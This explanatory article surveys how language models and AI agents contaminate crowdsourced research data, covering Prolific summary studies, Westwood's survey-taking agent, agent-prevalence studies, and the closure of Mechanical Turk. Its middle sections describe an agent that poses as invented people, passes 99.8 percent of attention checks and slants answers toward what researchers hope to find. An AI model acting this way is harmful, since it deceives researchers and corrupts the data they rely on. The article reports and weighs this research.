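In July 2023 the researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for research, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then divided 720 more workers into nine groups to see what would discourage this. They directly asked some groups not to use a language model, and asked others only to use their own words. They showed some groups the abstract as an image, so that its text could not be copied, and prevented others from copying or pasting at all. The table gives the estimated percentage of AI-written summaries.

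| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| "In your own words" | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct request | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the share by almost half. Asking workers afterwards was a poor way to find the remaining users: of 31 who had revealed their use of ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in parts of its web page, only 11 admitted it.

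The AI-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40 percent of the essential keywords compared with 31 percent for the human ones. They were also much more similar to one another. They might suit a requester who only wants good summaries, but they can't show how information gets lost when people summarise, which was the subject of the 2019 study.

### From summaries to clicks

Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether their first result extends to tasks that suit language models less well. There is reason to expect less AI use in rating tasks, where a worker usually submits only a click. A model can save several minutes of writing, but a worker who does not want to read a conversation can click at random, which is faster than consulting a chatbot. Many of the people who rated stories on Mechanical Turk in 2021 had evidently done something like that, without AI.

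Other uses of a model do affect clicks. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) lists advice and translation alongside handing over the whole task. A rater might ask a chatbot which of two replies is better and click on its choice. Translation might even improve the ratings of someone who reads little English. In either case the researcher receives an ordinary click, so a classifier has no text to examine.

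Raters who take advice from the same model also stop making independent mistakes. Suppose five raters are each right 70 percent of the time, so that a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. If two of them copy a model that is also right 70 percent of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 78 percent. If three copy it, the majority always matches the model and accuracy falls to 70 percent. Copying also raises agreement, so Krippendorff's alpha would make the ratings look more reliable even though they are less accurate.

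Asking raters to explain their scores in writing is no longer much of a defence either, since a model can write a plausible explanation for any score.

### A program that passes attention checks

An AI agent can complete a survey without a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one to find out whether researchers would notice. The program received an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income and home state for each run. It used OpenAI's o4-mini to answer every question as that person, and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

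The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit the education of the person it was posing as, naming 95.5 percent of state capitals correctly when posing as people with postgraduate degrees and 30 percent when posing as people who had not finished high school.

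The agent could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. This may matter more to anyone comparing two versions of a system, because an agent that guessed which chatbot was new could favour it and make the trial appear to succeed.

Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. That follows from the experiment, but the experiment does not measure how many such agents are in use, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise figure. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the argument treats three situations as one: a person who gets help from a model, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that is registered as a member of a platform and takes surveys unsupervised. Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent of the third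 kind would need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and on its behaviour across many surveys.

*PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected this reply in May 2026. The reply's authors include an employee and a former adviser of Prolific, which sells the kind of checked membership they describe. Their distinction is still useful, because passing one survey is much easier than keeping up an identity for months. The need to keep up an identity offered less protection on Mechanical Turk, where people could buy established accounts.

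### How common agents are

*PNAS* also published a follow-up in 2026, in which Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was already substantial. Rothschild and colleagues reply that the follow-up's figure for AI-assisted answers is probably too high, because there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick first applied routine measures against AI assistance. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tried to count agents more broadly, recruiting 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent of those from any other platform.

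Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that an earlier version had about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, plus 400 from Mechanical Turk, of which around 16 percent looked automated. The later version has the same number of responses, but its abstract describes 13 recruiting conditions on ten platforms, so the earlier count may have treated each condition as a company.

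Prolific funded the study and built the main detection tool. Two of the authors work there, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon, and a third used to advise the company. The others are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. In a pilot test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and cleared all 124 completed by people. Even so, it could wrongly flag up to about 2.4 percent of people. The 1 percent or less flagged on other platforms might therefore all be false alarms, but the figure for Mechanical Turk is far too high for that.

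The pilot cannot show how well the tool detects agents unlike those five, such as one designed to avoid detection. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the project, objects that outsiders cannot check the project's claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood, who has not released the agent's code. Giving outsiders access to the tool or the code might help cheats, but without that access nobody has publicly tested Westwood's agent against Prolific's tool.

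Gordon describes the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk as inconsistent, with low comprehension and low honesty. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore probably came from simple scripts, the kind that has existed for decades. If so, ordinary quality checks would catch many of them, and agents like the near-perfect one Westwood built were still rare at the time of the study.

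AI-assisted answers were more common than answers from agents. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a university in Vienna, cites a 2025 experiment by Celebi and colleagues in which a large majority of Mechanical Turk responses showed signs of AI assistance. Data from Prolific seemed comparable to laboratory data. But Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Prolific can more easily confirm that a member is a real person than that the person answered without AI.

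### What researchers did about it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The other 56 may have received some without noticing. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowd work, 60 percent had noticed some, perhaps because they knew better what to look for or had run more studies. People worried about the problem may also have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

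Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. Most of those 31 had warned workers or included attention checks, and ten had disabled copying and pasting. To identify AI-written answers afterwards, researchers mostly relied on their own impressions. The most common reasons for suspicion were AI-sounding style and unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only five had used detection software, which is itself unreliable.

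What they did next varied. They could report more than one response, so the numbers in the table overlap.

| Action | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the suspect answers | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Analysed them separately | 11 |
| Kept them like any others | 6 |
| Rejected the worker's submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Withheld payment | 7 |
| Took no action against the worker | 13 |

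Researchers who exclude an answer on suspicion lose some data, but if they reject the submission, they may penalise an honest worker for a writing style. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers run the analysis both with and without the suspect answers and report how they chose what to exclude. Researchers working with ratings would have to make that choice without most of these clues, although they could still see how fast someone answered.

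Some respondents had moved away from large crowds. One preferred a small in-house group whose answers could be checked at random. Others thought crowds could still work if the tasks were short, meaningful and fairly paid. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect or validate data.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

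Their results appeared in June 2026, shortly before the closure of Mechanical Turk, the best-known crdowdsourcing marketplace. In July, Amazon announced that the service would take no new customers from 30 July and said existing users "will not be impacted by this change". *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) predicted a complete shutdown. On 25 August, news broke that the service would end on 30 September.

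Amazon now describes Mechanical Turk as permanently closed. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the remaining work, and anything left unreviewed counted as approved. They can consult their transaction records until 28 January 2027. Two other Amazon services for labelling data and reviewing machine output, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to the same workers.

Amazon explained the closure in one sentence, saying that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". It did not publish the assessment, so more specific explanations come from others. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) points to newer competitors and AI-based platforms. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* links the closure to AI taking over simple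 data tasks. Both explanations are plausible and compatible with each other.

The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) also cites the 2023 estimate as a finding that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI to complete their tasks. That figure is the upper estimate from 46 summaries in a task chosen because ChatGPT does it easily. It is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole, and nothing Amazon has published suggests that it played a part in the decision to close Mechanical Turk.

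Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk from 2008, gives a worker's account of its history in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026). She began during maternity leave, adding keywords to photographs for extra cash, and the work later became her full-time job. One of her favourite tasks was finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labour, but moderating videos exposed many workers to disturbing images, including beheadings. Requesters could refuse to pay for finished work, and no one checked their reasons. Workers warned one another about bad requesters through Turkopticon, a site that grew into a worker-run organisation with Pawloski among its leaders. She found the closure bittersweet but not unexpected, because in her view Amazon had been withdrawing for years while rivals such as Prolific, Outlier and Mercor took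 its business.

The timing still surprised workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), another long-term worker and organiser, reports that only a fraction of users saw the on-screen notice at first. Most of the workers she met heard the news from each other. Amazon's email arrived two days later, about a month before the income stopped.

### Vetted panels and experts

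Researchers who relied on Mechanical Turk can move to a panel whose operator recruits and checks its own members. In the study of agents, people on these direct panels gave better answers than people on platforms that mix their own members with other companies', and people from marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers gave the worst. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of AI assistance. Careless or dishonest people are therefore still a bigger problem than AI, and a researcher who worries only about AI may overlook them.

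The study found that direct panels charge more per response but cost the least per response of acceptable quality. For example, a hypothetical marketplace that charges $1 per response and delivers 40 usable responses in every 100 would cost $2.50 per usable response, while a panel that charges $2 and delivers 90 would cost $2.22. Prolific, which paid for the study, runs a direct panel and so benefits from this conclusion. The finding is consistent with the evidence that unscreened Mechanical Turk workers gave a lot of bad data, but a comparison funded by someone else would be more convincing.

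Companies that train AI models have also turned to specialists. According to The Next Web, demand for labelled data has grown, and newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents each. Expertise helps most when raters might otherwise overlook something. The English teachers who rated stories in 2021 were better than the crowd at telling human from machine writing, but their ratings of coherence agreed hardly more than the crowd's did. On matters of taste, experts may simply disagree among themselves as the crowd does, and they may want different things from a chatbot than its users do.

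### Language models as raters

If some raters are going to ask a language model anyway, a developer could ask it directly. Veselovsky and colleagues make this point in their first paper, arguing that it would probably cost less and that the developer would at least know where the answers came from. They cite early studies in which models labelled text more accurately than crowd workers, and one in which a model outperformed experts. They also cite work showing that models often fail to reproduce how people behave.

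How well a model's judgements match people's depends a good deal on the question. Velutharambath and colleagues ran a small comparison while analysing their own survey. Two of them read 127 free-text answers and listed the 26 themes they found. An AI model, Qwen 3.5, was given the same task and found largely the same themes, though it split them into many near-duplicates and added two that the researchers had missed. One of the researchers then did the counting by hand. The match can be much worse when people have to guess, as the crowd workers did when they judged from tweets how long someone would stay in a city.

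Models do not always agree with each other either, particularly when they score answers one at a time. A developer who switches AI judges may therefore get a different reward from the same conversations.

Westwood's agent shows another way model answers can go wrong. Each invented person gave believable answers, but the group did not resemble a real population. None of those under 30 owned a home, while 94 percent of those over 65 did. The model also never agreed with either of two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, probably because of its safety training, though a different prompt corrected this. Westwood was not trying to reproduce national statistics, but a developer who wants to know what fraction of users would dislike a reply needs the unusual answers as well as the typical ones.

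A high rate of agreement with people would not show that a model reflects the full range of their preferences. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, as InstructGPT's contractors may have done, a model that always chose the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen person 84 percent of the time. It would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but it would never choose the answer the other 16 percent preferred.
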